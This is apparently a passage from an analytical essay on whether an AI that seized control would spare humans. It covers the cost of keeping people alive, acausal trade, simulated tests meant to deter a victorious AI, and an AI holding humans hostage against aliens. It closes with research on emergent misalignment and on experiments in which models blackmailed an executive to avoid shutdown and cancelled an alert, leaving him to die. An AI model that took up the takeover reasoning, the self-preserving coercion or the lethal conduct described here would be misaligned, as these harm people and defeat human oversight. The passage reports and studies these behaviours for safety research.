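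*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, traces this to an assumption in Ricardo's original model that either country can refuse a bad price and go on supporting itself. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal can each make both cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each worker to do the work that suited them best, but how they lived would depend on him. *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly argues that the law of comparative advantage doesn't rule out killing a trading partner and taking their property being more profitable than trade. European colonists traded a great deal with Native Americans and took their land anyway.

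People could also starve without anyone robbing them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the market wage for someone's labour can be less than the cost of feeding them. An AI might always have some job it would pay a person to do, but the pay might be a penny a day while AIs were bidding up the price of farmland. According to Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, the law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade, but not how they will divide the gains. The gains could also disappear once an AI had to explain the job, supervise the worker and correct the mistakes. One commenter compared this to a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

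Something like this has already happened to horses. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. Engines had taken over their work, and for most owners a horse was no longer worth the cost of feeding it. The commenter adds that the number has since risen to about 6.65 million because people enjoy riding.

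Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, thinks people would do better against AI than horses did against engines, for three reasons. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas AIs are far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, which leaves people room to specialise. A horse can't drive a tractor, but people can use new technology to produce more. People will also own the AIs and spend some of the profits on things other people make.

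The third reason disappears in a takeover, because the AIs would own themselves and everything else. The other two are weaker without it. A person with advanced machinery might produce a lot, but the AI could probably run the machinery itself and use the person's food, land and energy for something else. Tabarrok himself says that the worst case for people would be fairly expensive robots with humanlike intelligence that replaced many workers but brought little other technological growth or income. An AI with an expanding industry might well bring the growth, but people would have no claim on the income.

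### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) gives a more unusual reason to expect trade. She thinks that people who say an AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants, misunderstand why we don't trade with ants. Ants could do a lot of work that we would gladly trade for, such as cleaning pipes, mending cracks and chasing other insects off crops. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would offer in return.

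She imagines offering a million ants $5 a day to keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. They eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. If a colony of meat ants strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that people drop less than that in crumbs there each day, so the ants could do the job. By comparison, a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

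We can't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, but an AI could talk to people. Grace adds that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to move out of the way. If we could promise ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. An AI that wanted to build on a city could similarly ask the residents to leave.

This is a good objection to the analogy, but it gives people limited protection. A plate of honey every day for ever costs more than one tin of poison, so a householder who didn't mind killing ants might still buy the poison. The residents of the city would also need somewhere else to live, and an AI that wanted all the land, or was about to heat the whole planet, would have nowhere to send them. Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. She doubts this would happen as soon as AIs became powerful,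 and expects us to keep some niche uses for a while.

People would probably be most useful to an AI just after a takeover, when it had few robots and needed humans to mine, build and repair. It would then have a selfish reason to keep many of them fed. But their work would include building the machines that replaced them, and Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would eventually turn their atoms into better workers. He gives the example of cows, which people keep largely because nobody can yet make meat and milk as cheaply without them. If a factory could do that, most cows would no longer have a purpose. Some horses were kept after they stopped being useful because people were fond of them.

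## What sparing humanity would cost, and what might make an AI pay it

An AI that kept people because it liked having them around would have to give something up to do so, just as people who keep horses for pleasure have to pay for hay. Its decision would depend on how much it had to give up and how much it cared about keeping people. For an AI that expected to own far more than the Earth, the sacrifice looks extremely small.

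### The price

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky puts the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth. Human bodies need far less. Each runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion use 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them, but even if growing the food took a hundred times the energy people got from eating it, the share would be only 2 × 10⁻¹³.

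A patient AI that wanted to settle as much of the universe as possible could be far more generous than that. Greenblatt estimates that it could give people a star permanently and lose less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources within its reach. The main loss from keeping people alive would come from delay, since distant galaxies keep moving out of reach.

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He thinks the delay would be only days or hours under MIRI's picture of very fast progress, which he finds implausible. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month, is fairly sure it would be less than a year, and puts the loss at well under a billionth. Neither derives these figures from a detailed model of an AI's industry. Still,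 if an AI loses less than a billionth of its resources from a month's delay, it would lose something like a ten-millionth from a delay a hundred times as long.

### Earth, shelters or software

An AI could keep people alive without keeping their planet alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt compares three ways of sparing them:

| What the AI preserves | What people would have | Rough cost to the AI |
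|---|---|---|
| Earth | A planet they can live on | Probably under a billionth of its long-run resources |
| People in shelters | Their bodies, but perhaps no oceans or wildlife | Less than preserving Earth |
| Uploads | A life as software | Perhaps a trillionth |

To use shelters, the AI could let its industry grow at full speed until it could house everyone, then slow down enough to keep the air and temperature survivable while it moved people in. After that it could boil the oceans. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month. Preserving Earth would take longer because more of the growth would have to happen in space. One commenter thought it might matter a great deal to an AI whether it could build its first solar collectors from the Earth or had to start with the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt replied that the delay would be less than three years and probably less than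 one, which he still valued at around a billionth.

His estimate for uploads is less settled. In the discussion under his notes, he pointed out that an AI would have to round people up to scan their brains, just as it would to put them in shelters, so the delays might be similar. If so, an AI that wanted people to live would save little time by uploading them instead. The choice matters because many people would regard uploading as death. One commenter predicted that a large part of the public, including many religious people, would find it more frightening than dying.

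The option that would take the fewest resources is to scan everyone's brain and never run the scans. Greenblatt counts that as death. He doesn't expect it if the AI has any motive at all to run the scans, because running some of them would take almost no resources.

An AI that cared about more species would have to give up more resources to keep them alive. Another commenter suggested that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, in which case it would have to preserve whole ecosystems rather than just provide shelters for humans.

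### Why the first years are the expensive ones

All these fractions give the resources people need as a share of everything an AI might eventually own. Just after a takeover, it would own very little of that. The 800 gigawatts that human bodies use are about 4% of the world's present energy supply, and farming, heating and housing would take much more.

But giving people a large share of resources at the start can delay an AI's growth only briefly. Suppose an industry would double every year if it reinvested everything, and that people permanently take a fixed amount equal to a fraction *f* of its starting resources. In the long run, the industry will be 1 − *f* times the size it would otherwise have been, which puts it log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) doublings behind. If people take 4%, the delay is about three weeks. If they take half, it is a year, and if they take 90%, it is a little over three years.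 The industry fails to grow at all only if people need everything the AI starts with.

So a patient and secure AI could spare people even when it had few resources. Greenblatt thinks a small concern for humans might not save them from an impatient AI if a month's delay meant losing much more than a millionth of what it valued.

The AI would also have to decide whether to spare people, and start protecting them, before its energy supply had grown enough to make their needs negligible. After ten doublings of that supply, the energy in people's food would have fallen from 4% of the total to 0.004%. But if all the AI's industry were on Earth and ran on nuclear power, its waste heat would by then have caused about 12 K of warming.

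### What $100 a year would buy

The sacrifice would be so small that Christiano expects even a slight preference about humans to determine what an AI does with them. He compares it with human spending. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he says most societies would spend more than that on many things, including protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a billionth is about $100,000 a year, roughly what it costs to employ one or two park rangers.

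The comparison conveys the scale well, but it makes an AI look a little too likely to spare humanity. There are eight billion people with different tastes, and any one of them could spend the $100. If only one person in a million cared about an obscure beetle, that would still be 8,000 people, and one of them would probably pay to save it. A single AI doesn't have that variety, so it would make the equivalent sacrifice only if some of its own motives favoured people and influenced what it did. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which would make this more likely.

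### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's reply compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, then $77.18 is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault won't send you $77.18, even though he can easily afford it.

Yudkowsky says he meant this only as a narrow reply to the argument from the size of the solar system. The example shows that being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Even if he spent his whole fortune $77 at a time, he could buy only about two billion things, and there are many more possible things than that.

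That refutes the argument from size, but it doesn't address Christiano's position, because he never claimed that a completely indifferent AI would spare anyone. The analogy has several weaknesses as a guide to what an AI with mixed motives would do, and commenters under the essay pointed out most of them.

Arnault does give money away, around $100 million according to one commenter. That is about 0.06% of his $170 billion, more than a million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. He also has a good reason to refuse you, because billions of other people could ask for the same thing. Giving everyone $77 would cost him more than $600 billion, which he doesn't have, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. Humanity would also be asking to keep something it already has, rather than asking for a gift as you are. A fairer question might be whether Arnault would pay $77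 to avoid wiping out a harmless alien species, which he probably would.

Another commenter replied that this still gives humanity a special place among good causes, which an AI may not do. He imagined a distant descendant of today's language models explaining why it wouldn't preserve an Earth for the people who built its early ancestors. If it did, every generation of obsolete AIs since then would want one too. It added that people had done little for the Neanderthals, and that if it wanted humans for research, it could simulate them as they were in 1999 with far fewer resources than it would need to look after the living ones.

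Someone answered that people are unusual because they started the whole process. I find that only partly reassuring, since an AI that found people interesting for this reason might be content to keep records of them rather than keep them alive.

### A share of everything, or a low place on the list

One commenter under Greenblatt's notes thought that arguments like Christiano's depend on a mistake about what it means to care slightly. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. You care about apples 1% as much as peaches, but you don't spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples, because you buy peaches every time. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise find a better use for each galaxy than saving humanity, and so never save it.

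Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would lose one by sparing people. If it values each galaxy at 1 and human survival at 0.01, sparing them would leave it 0.99 worse off, so it wouldn't do it. It would make the same choice with ten galaxies or a trillion, and its wealth doesn't help people. But if it devotes a billionth of whatever it owns to people, it will give up the galaxy, and it would give up more if it were richer.

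The commenter thought an AI would act in this more generous way only if it had some special reason to divide its resources among different uses. It might like variety, or it might value each extra galaxy less than the last. If it valued the logarithm of the number of galaxies, for example, losing one galaxy in a billion would reduce that value by only about 0.000000001. A concern for people worth 0.01 on the same scale would be ten million times what was needed to outweigh the loss.

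Greenblatt defines a small concern as a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how much those resources could achieve. He denies relying on variety or diminishing returns, and would call the taste for apples a slight preference instead. He concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would probably kill people, since it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. But he thinks many minds care about more than the final arrangement, and says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

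His critic found this absurd as a prediction about superintelligence, because a mind that generally failed to care more when more was at stake, as people often do, would be bad at many other things. Another commenter tried to show how much computing an AI would give up by keeping people alive. A kilogram of matter could perform roughly 10³⁵ operations a second. If a comfortable life takes equipment weighing a hundred times as much as the person, then for each second of that life the AI gives up as much computing as all of today's computers could do in three billion years.

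Setting aside 8,000 kilograms for each of eight billion people would take 64 trillion kilograms, or about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. Whether an AI would consider that a large sacrifice depends on whether it thinks in totals or in shares, which we can't learn from these figures.

Greenblatt's reply therefore clarifies what he means but doesn't show that AIs are likely to care in this way. If a small concern is defined as one that would lead an AI to use the resources needed to spare people, then it would be enough to save them by definition. People spend money on some of their small concerns and not on others. A family that gives 1% of its income to a church will usually give more after a pay rise, and the same family may quite like apples but never buy one.

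Even an AI that set aside shares of its resources might have too many causes to support. If it wanted to give a billionth of its resources to each of ten billion causes, most would get nothing or much less than they needed. Greenblatt also notes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities. A company may sincerely want to save the hedgehogs on its building site but never give anyone the job. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this than we are, and that it probably wouldn't forget people it wanted to save.

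### Where a little concern might come from

Today's language models first learn to predict text written by people, and developers then train them to be helpful and considerate. This could leave an AI with some human kindness even if its developers failed to give it the aims they intended. Christiano also argues from the example of humans, who spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. A tiny amount of kindness takes so few resources that competition would hardly select against it. And if an AI's preferences have many unrelated parts, one of them is more likely to favour people.

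Yudkowsky has replied that human kindness depends on several accidents of history that an AI wouldn't share, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of living among allies. Christiano thinks the list supports his own view. He argues that if ten different accidents each pushed humans towards kindness, then kindness can't be such an unusual outcome, and training an AI on human text might well supply ten others. I find Christiano's argument stronger, although a single kind species is weak evidence.

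Soares doesn't think present models show much sign of caring. When a commenter asked why their apparent concern for people didn't count against his view, he answered that they plainly understand something about human values, but that predicting what a caring person would say is different from caring. The commenter replied that developers no longer train models only to predict but also to favour some answers over others, which looks like a simple form of valuing, and that the models' good grasp of human concepts should make the right values easier to teach.

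An AI could care enough to spare people without being fond of them. Another commenter under the same essay expected AIs shaped by human culture to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests count morally. Such an AI wouldn't want to create people if there were none, but it would leave us alone because we are already here. It would do the same for a civilisation of octopuses.

In the discussion under Greenblatt's notes, a critic objected that very few of the motives a mind could have include respect for the wishes of existing creatures. Greenblatt replied that humans had developed such respect anyway. He gave the example of people who control the stars and meet aliens who want to go on living on their planet instead of becoming computer hardware, and asked whether those people would do anything to the aliens as bad as killing them.

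Someone replied by imagining a different planet, where the inhabitants are conscious and conventional morality holds that the best thing they can do is build a machine that turns everyone, including the children, into paperclips. They would strongly object to being stopped, but many humans would surely want to stop them by force. The example shows that even people who believe in respecting other creatures' wishes do so only within limits. Ordinary humans are much more like Greenblatt's aliens, though, since they mainly want an AI to let them live. Still, an AI might find something in human life, perhaps the way we treat animals, as intolerable as we would find the paperclip machine.

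An AI might also start out with this respect and lose it after further thought. People once cared a great deal about what the gods wanted, and many of their descendants stopped because they no longer believed the gods existed. A superintelligence might come to see caring about "what existing people want" as a similar confusion. But people have been thinking about ethics for a long time, and most still believe it's wrong to kill someone who wants to live.

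### Whether a little is nearly as hard as a lot

Soares argues that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely, if that care has to survive as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its goals. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing at all.

He gives the example of monkeys, which behave in ways that spread their genes, and may even make sacrifices for close relatives, but have no concept of genetic fitness. You therefore couldn't make a monkey pursue genetic fitness by strengthening an idea it already has. Similarly, a language model that expresses decent moral views might lack any clear concept of human welfare that would still produce good results when a superintelligence pursued it as far as it could.

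A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that if AIs reliably had a little concern for people, developers could simply amplify it, and alignment would be fairly easy. Since alignment seems hard, the commenter concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to have even that much concern.

I don't think that follows. Developers might be unable to find a faint motive inside an AI, let alone strengthen it without changing anything else. People are somewhat kind, and nobody has found a reliable way to make them much kinder. More can also go wrong when an AI redesigns the universe on our behalf, because it has to understand nearly everything we value. To decide whether to slow down for a month, it only has to understand that most people don't want to die, which is one of the easier facts to learn about them.

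Soares's argument is stronger on how good the result would be. A slight concern for something close to human welfare might lead an AI to alter people instead of protecting them. It is also easier to believe that an AI will have some faint feeling about people than to predict what that feeling will be.

### Selling people to aliens

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody paid it to. People couldn't arrange this by making the AI promise, before it took over, to look after them afterwards. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The payment would have to come from someone the AI couldn't rob or ignore.

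Aliens are one possibility. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet other civilisations.
2. Some of them may want humans to survive, out of kindness or curiosity.
3. They may be willing to pay more than it costs to keep people alive.
4. An AI that foresees this has a selfish reason to keep people until a buyer turns up.

The AI could gain from sparing people even if it thought a sale was unlikely. Suppose sparing them used a billionth of its resources and it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a buyer. It would come out ahead, on average, if the buyer offered something worth more than a millionth of the AI's resources. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay compared people to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. The owner may not like it but might keep it in case a collector wants it.

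The same commenter thought that sparing people could also help an AI's reputation. If Arnault killed his mother for $77 and other billionaires heard about it, they might reasonably hesitate to do business with him. Similarly, a powerful alien might be wary of an AI that had destroyed its own creators when it could have spared them using almost none of its resources. Others in the thread doubted that aliens would draw this lesson. Aliens might see humans as more like rocks than trading partners, and cheating someone who can't retaliate is weak evidence of how you treat someone who can. That is a fair point, but an alien who feared becoming the weaker party one day would still have reason to care how the AI had treated humans.

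Soares and Yudkowsky both take alien buyers fairly seriously. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them.

The possibility of storing brain-states is also the main problem with the argument. A buyer who was merely curious might prefer a perfect copy of humanity from the year of the takeover to its descendants after a million years in captivity. The AI would have to decide what to keep long before it knew who the buyers were, and copies would appeal to more kinds of buyer. It could rebuild the solar system later for any who wanted that too. A commercially minded AI might therefore scan everyone and let their bodies die.

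Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something that people consider as bad as death. A buyer who cared about humans would presumably care about their wishes, and might offer the AI more to respect them. His opponent thought that advanced aliens might care about our wishes roughly as much as we care about the wishes of trees. We may protect a forest without considering what the trees would want.

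Even a buyer who insisted on living people might not want all eight billion. A few thousand would be enough to keep the species going, so a sale could prevent extinction and still let nearly everyone die.

### Deals without contact

Some people think that an AI could be paid by someone it will never meet. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Suppose that the universe is very large, or that it has many branches in which history went differently. In some places humans lose control to an AI, and in others they build an AI that does what they want. The trade would work as follows:

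1. The humans who succeeded want people elsewhere to survive.
2. They work out what the AIs that took over elsewhere would value, such as paperclips.
3. They make some paperclips in their own part of the universe, but only for the kinds of AI that they predict would spare people in return.
4. An AI that has taken over predicts this policy. It spares its people because it wants there to be more paperclips, even in places it will never see.

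How much humans would have to give AIs in return for sparing people depends on how often humans keep control. If AIs take over a thousand worlds for every one that people keep, and sparing people uses a billionth of each AI's resources, the humans who keep control can compensate all of the AIs with a millionth of their own resources. They might well think that worthwhile. Christiano expects that people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. But if humans keep control of only one world in a trillion, the same trade would take a thousand times everything they own. The trade is possible only if solving alignment isn't too unlikely, unless aliens or other AIs who care about people are willing to provide the compensation instead.

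In a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent doesn't need to predict any particular partner. It reasons that many similar agents elsewhere face similar choices, and treats its own decision as evidence about theirs. If it gives up a little to help others, it can expect many of them to do the same, and some of them to help it. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares says it has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it closely.

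In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares also argues against the broader hope that agents who reason in these ways would be friendly to everyone. His example is the suggestion that an AI bent on making paperclips would leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. An agent that is good at making deals makes them when it benefits from them, so the AI would spare people for this reason only if someone wanted them alive and could reward it for doing so.

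Greenblatt thinks somebody probably would. He allows that most agents, including humans in other branches, might have better uses for their resources than rescuing us. But a rescue would take so few resources that a tiny fraction of these agents could provide them. The AI would also have to care about events in places it can't affect directly, which he doesn't take for granted. An AI that wanted paperclips only in its own galaxy, for example, would have nothing to gain.

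Other buyers might want something else. A commenter compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which says you should believe in God because the reward would be infinite if he exists. The usual objection is that there might be several gods with different demands. Similarly, an AI might conclude that some distant buyers would reward it for keeping humans alive, others for freezing them, and others for whatever it could build on the land humans occupy. The buyers who want living humans would have to outbid the rest. Nobody has shown that they would, though it is easier to see why someone would reward an AI for saving people than for killing them.

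### The fear of a test

An AI that dismissed acausal trade might still worry that its takeover wasn't real. Rolf Nelson proposed making use of this on an internet message board in 2007, and Bostrom discussed it in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". More recently, Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defended the idea against Soares. The basic mechanism has four steps:

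1. Humans who have kept control of their world, or sympathetic aliens, run many simulations in which an AI seems to have just conquered its planet.
2. The AI in the simulation can't tell that it is in one.
3. If it spares the simulated people, its testers give it some of what it wants in the real world. If it kills them, it gets nothing.
4. An AI that really has taken over can't rule out that it is being tested, so it has a reason to spare people just in case.

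This only requires an AI to weigh an ordinary loss against an uncertain reward, not to accept any unusual theory of decision-making. If sparing people means giving up a billionth of a universe, and the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a test, it does better to spare them if the reward is larger than a thousandth of a universe. A smaller reward would be enough if it thought a test was more likely.

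The testers would have to fool a superintelligence. They would have some advantages, since they could own many galaxies by then and would need to simulate only the short period before the AI made its decision. But the AI might find a flaw in the simulation, or conclude with good reason that no one could have the resources to produce such a detailed world. It might also care only about the world it seems to be in, so that a reward outside the simulation would not influence it. And it could adopt a policy of ignoring such offers, because obeying every tester it can imagine would keep it from getting anything done.

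The objection about rival buyers also applies here. For every imagined tester who rewards mercy, the AI can imagine another who rewards fast growth, so it would need some reason to think that those who reward mercy are more common. One plausible reason is that civilisations that have narrowly survived their own AIs would have a motive to run this particular test.

The simulation argument and acausal trade could come too late to save most people. If an AI's best plan for seizing power involves a plague, it may kill them before it has thought carefully about testers or distant trading partners. Greenblatt doubts this would happen in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the AIs are very capable for some time before they release their weapons. He thinks they could probably have worked out such trades first. A weaker AI in more of a hurry might not work them out in time.

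An AI that spared people only because it feared it was being tested would also have less reason to keep sparing them as it grew more confident that it wasn't. After settling a thousand galaxies without any sign of a tester, it might conclude that its takeover had been real. By then, though, keeping people alive would take an even smaller share of its resources.

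## Deliberate harm: hostility, threats and goals about humans

An AI could care a little about people and still have a stronger reason to harm them. It would give up almost nothing by growing a month more slowly for their sake, but much more by forgoing something it badly wants and can get only by hurting them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that preventing most deaths of this kind would probably require concern for human life to be one of the AI's top priorities.

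An AI that kills to defeat resistance can stop once people are helpless. Three other motives could outlast a complete victory:

- The AI wants people dead or suffering for its own sake.
- It harms people to put pressure on someone who cares about them.
- It wants something from people, or wants them to be a certain way, and getting it amounts to killing them.

### Spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. An AI that counts someone else's loss as a gain is spiteful in this sense, even if it doesn't feel hatred as people do.

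Macé and colleagues worry that training could select for this motive. For example, an AI trained on zero-sum contests might learn to value its opponents' losses, and might keep valuing them even in situations where both sides could do well.

Spite also makes war more likely, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept. In the earlier bargaining example, an AI has a 70% chance of winning and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. An AI that cared only about its own share would accept anything above 0.6, and people would let it have up to 0.8. If it valued each unit that people lost as much as each unit it gained, it would demand at least 0.7, which would rule out half of the deals that could have prevented the war.

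Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because poorly specified goals and careless institutions can cause a catastrophe without malice. They are right that a catastrophe doesn't require hatred, but hatred would still matter to people living under an AI, because a ruler that wanted them to suffer would have a reason to keep them alive.

### Hostages

After a takeover, an AI would gain little by threatening people on Earth, since it could take whatever they had. To benefit from a threat, it would have to target someone whose resources it couldn't take. The most likely targets are the same parties who might offer the AI something to keep humanity alive, such as aliens, or humans elsewhere who had kept control of their own AIs. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would care about killing a powerless group of people, but he gives threats as one possible reason.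 The AI might make the threat itself, or carry one out for another system in exchange for something.

Suppose an AI demands a galaxy from some aliens and threatens to torture everyone on Earth if they refuse. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will agree, its expected gain is a thousandth of a galaxy, or roughly a hundred million stars if the galaxy is large. People need only a tiny fraction of one star's output, so the AI could carry out its threat every time the aliens refuse and still gain more resources than it uses, on average.

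The aliens could try to protect people by refusing all such demands, as some governments refuse to pay ransoms to discourage kidnapping. An AI that was sure they would refuse would have no reason to threaten them. But it might wrongly expect them to give in, or hurt people anyway so that others would take its next threat seriously.

Greenblatt thinks threats of this kind would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. A threat is more effective the more its target dreads it, and an AI can't use dead hostages again. An AI would take humans hostage only if someone else valued them, so the existence of distant strangers who care about humanity could put people in danger as well as save them.

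### People as the AI would like them

An AI might bear people no ill will even if it rewired every brain to approve of it, or replaced people with versions it preferred, perhaps calmer ones who were easier to help. It might even think it was doing them a favour.

It would be strange for an AI with a randomly chosen goal to take such a specific interest in humans. But people are present throughout the training of a language model. They wrote most of the text it learns from, and they judge many of its answers. Greenblatt thinks an AI might latch onto something about people simply because they are so prominent in its training. One way this could happen is as follows:

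1. Developers want a helpful AI, so they reward answers that people rate highly.
2. Helping people and pleasing them usually go together during training, so the rewards don't distinguish between the two.
3. The AI ends up wanting approval.
4. While it is weak, it can get approval only by being helpful. Once it is in control, it can get far more by altering the people who give it.

This too could be worse than death. An AI that wanted admirers might keep the people it had altered alive for as long as it could. If some part of them still objected, they might be unable to say so.

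### What reflection would change

Greenblatt doubts that such a specific aim would last. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably endorse something less specific than caring in this way about the people alive today. An AI that wanted approval might wonder why the approval had to come from the eight billion human brains that exist now. It could then build new minds that approved of it more reliably and used less energy.

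An AI that lost interest in people would no longer try to rewire them, but they still might not survive. It might cover their farmland with machines to house its new admirers. Whether people lived would again depend on whether the AI, now indifferent to them, had some other small reason to spare them.

Reflection might also fail to remove the aim. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that some malevolent people may endorse their malevolence on reflection, and that followers of fanatical ideologies protect their beliefs by forbidding criticism and treating doubters as evil. The essay is about humans, but an AI might also approve of its own cruelty or refuse to question it. Reflection seems more likely to remove an accidental fixation on people than a hatred the AI endorses.

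Greenblatt considers active motives to kill people pretty unlikely and expects them to cause only a small fraction of deaths. He gives little argument for this beyond the point about reflection. Nobody can observe the motives of an AI that doesn't exist yet, so researchers can only look for early signs in current models.

### Models that talk like villains

In 2025, Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The researchers then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model expressed a willingness to harm and kill humans and a wish to take over the world. Nothing in the training examples had expressed such views. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. (Ariel Goldstein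 co-wrote the 2026 paper. Simon Goldstein is the one who applied Fearon's model of war to AI.)

The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear in two control experiments, one using secure code as training examples and the other using insecure code presented as educational. Writing flawed code for a lesson is helpful, whereas slipping it into someone's working program is a betrayal. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would do the latter, as well as how to write bad code.

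*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found support for this inside the model. The team produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

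The team then broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features and looked for ones that the bad training had strengthened. The feature they named "toxic persona" controlled the misalignment most strongly. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the retrained models less malicious. The reasoning that some models wrote out before answering included references to having a "bad boy" persona. Training the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples suppressed its misalignment completely.

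The villain persona may come from stories in the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and searched a million web documents for text related to them. The search repeatedly turned up narratives about villainous characters and domination. But changing the early training data may not be enough to prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training data differed, and all of them became misaligned after further training on each of three harmful datasets, including models that had started out much better behaved than the others.

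In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on harmful data gave their most evil answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance from the data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73. When they told a model to act evil, they found no such pattern. They therefore reject the idea that the trained model switches to an evil persona, because such a model should be evil whatever the question.

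They also found that the format of the examples mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar fragility. A few good examples could at first correct a misaligned model, but this turned out to depend largely on differences in the length of the answers.

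In the largest replication so far, Schreiber and Goldstein collected more than a million responses from GPT-4o and 12 open models, which anyone can download. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it consistently. One was DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

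Both of these models had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and larger models were generally more susceptible to misalignment. The researchers found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier.

The models in these experiments produced hostile text but showed no plan to hurt anyone. They were answering questions and had nothing to gain from threatening people, so role-play, or something even shallower, explains the results better than lasting hatred does. An AI that conquered the Earth while acting like a villain would still be as dangerous as one that meant it, and the experiments show that training can accidentally make a model act this way. But a disposition that depends so much on the format of the training examples seems unlikely to guide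 an AI throughout a takeover.

### The executive in the server room

In a second set of experiments from 2025, models could act as well as talk. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from various developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and replace it, and that he is having an affair. In some versions, other emails show that Kyle's colleagues have already failed to talk him out of the shutdown.

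Five leading models, each from a different company, blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did it most often and DeepSeek-R1 least.

In a more extreme scenario, Kyle is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen. An automatic alert calls for help, but the model can cancel it. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time and left him to die. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived".

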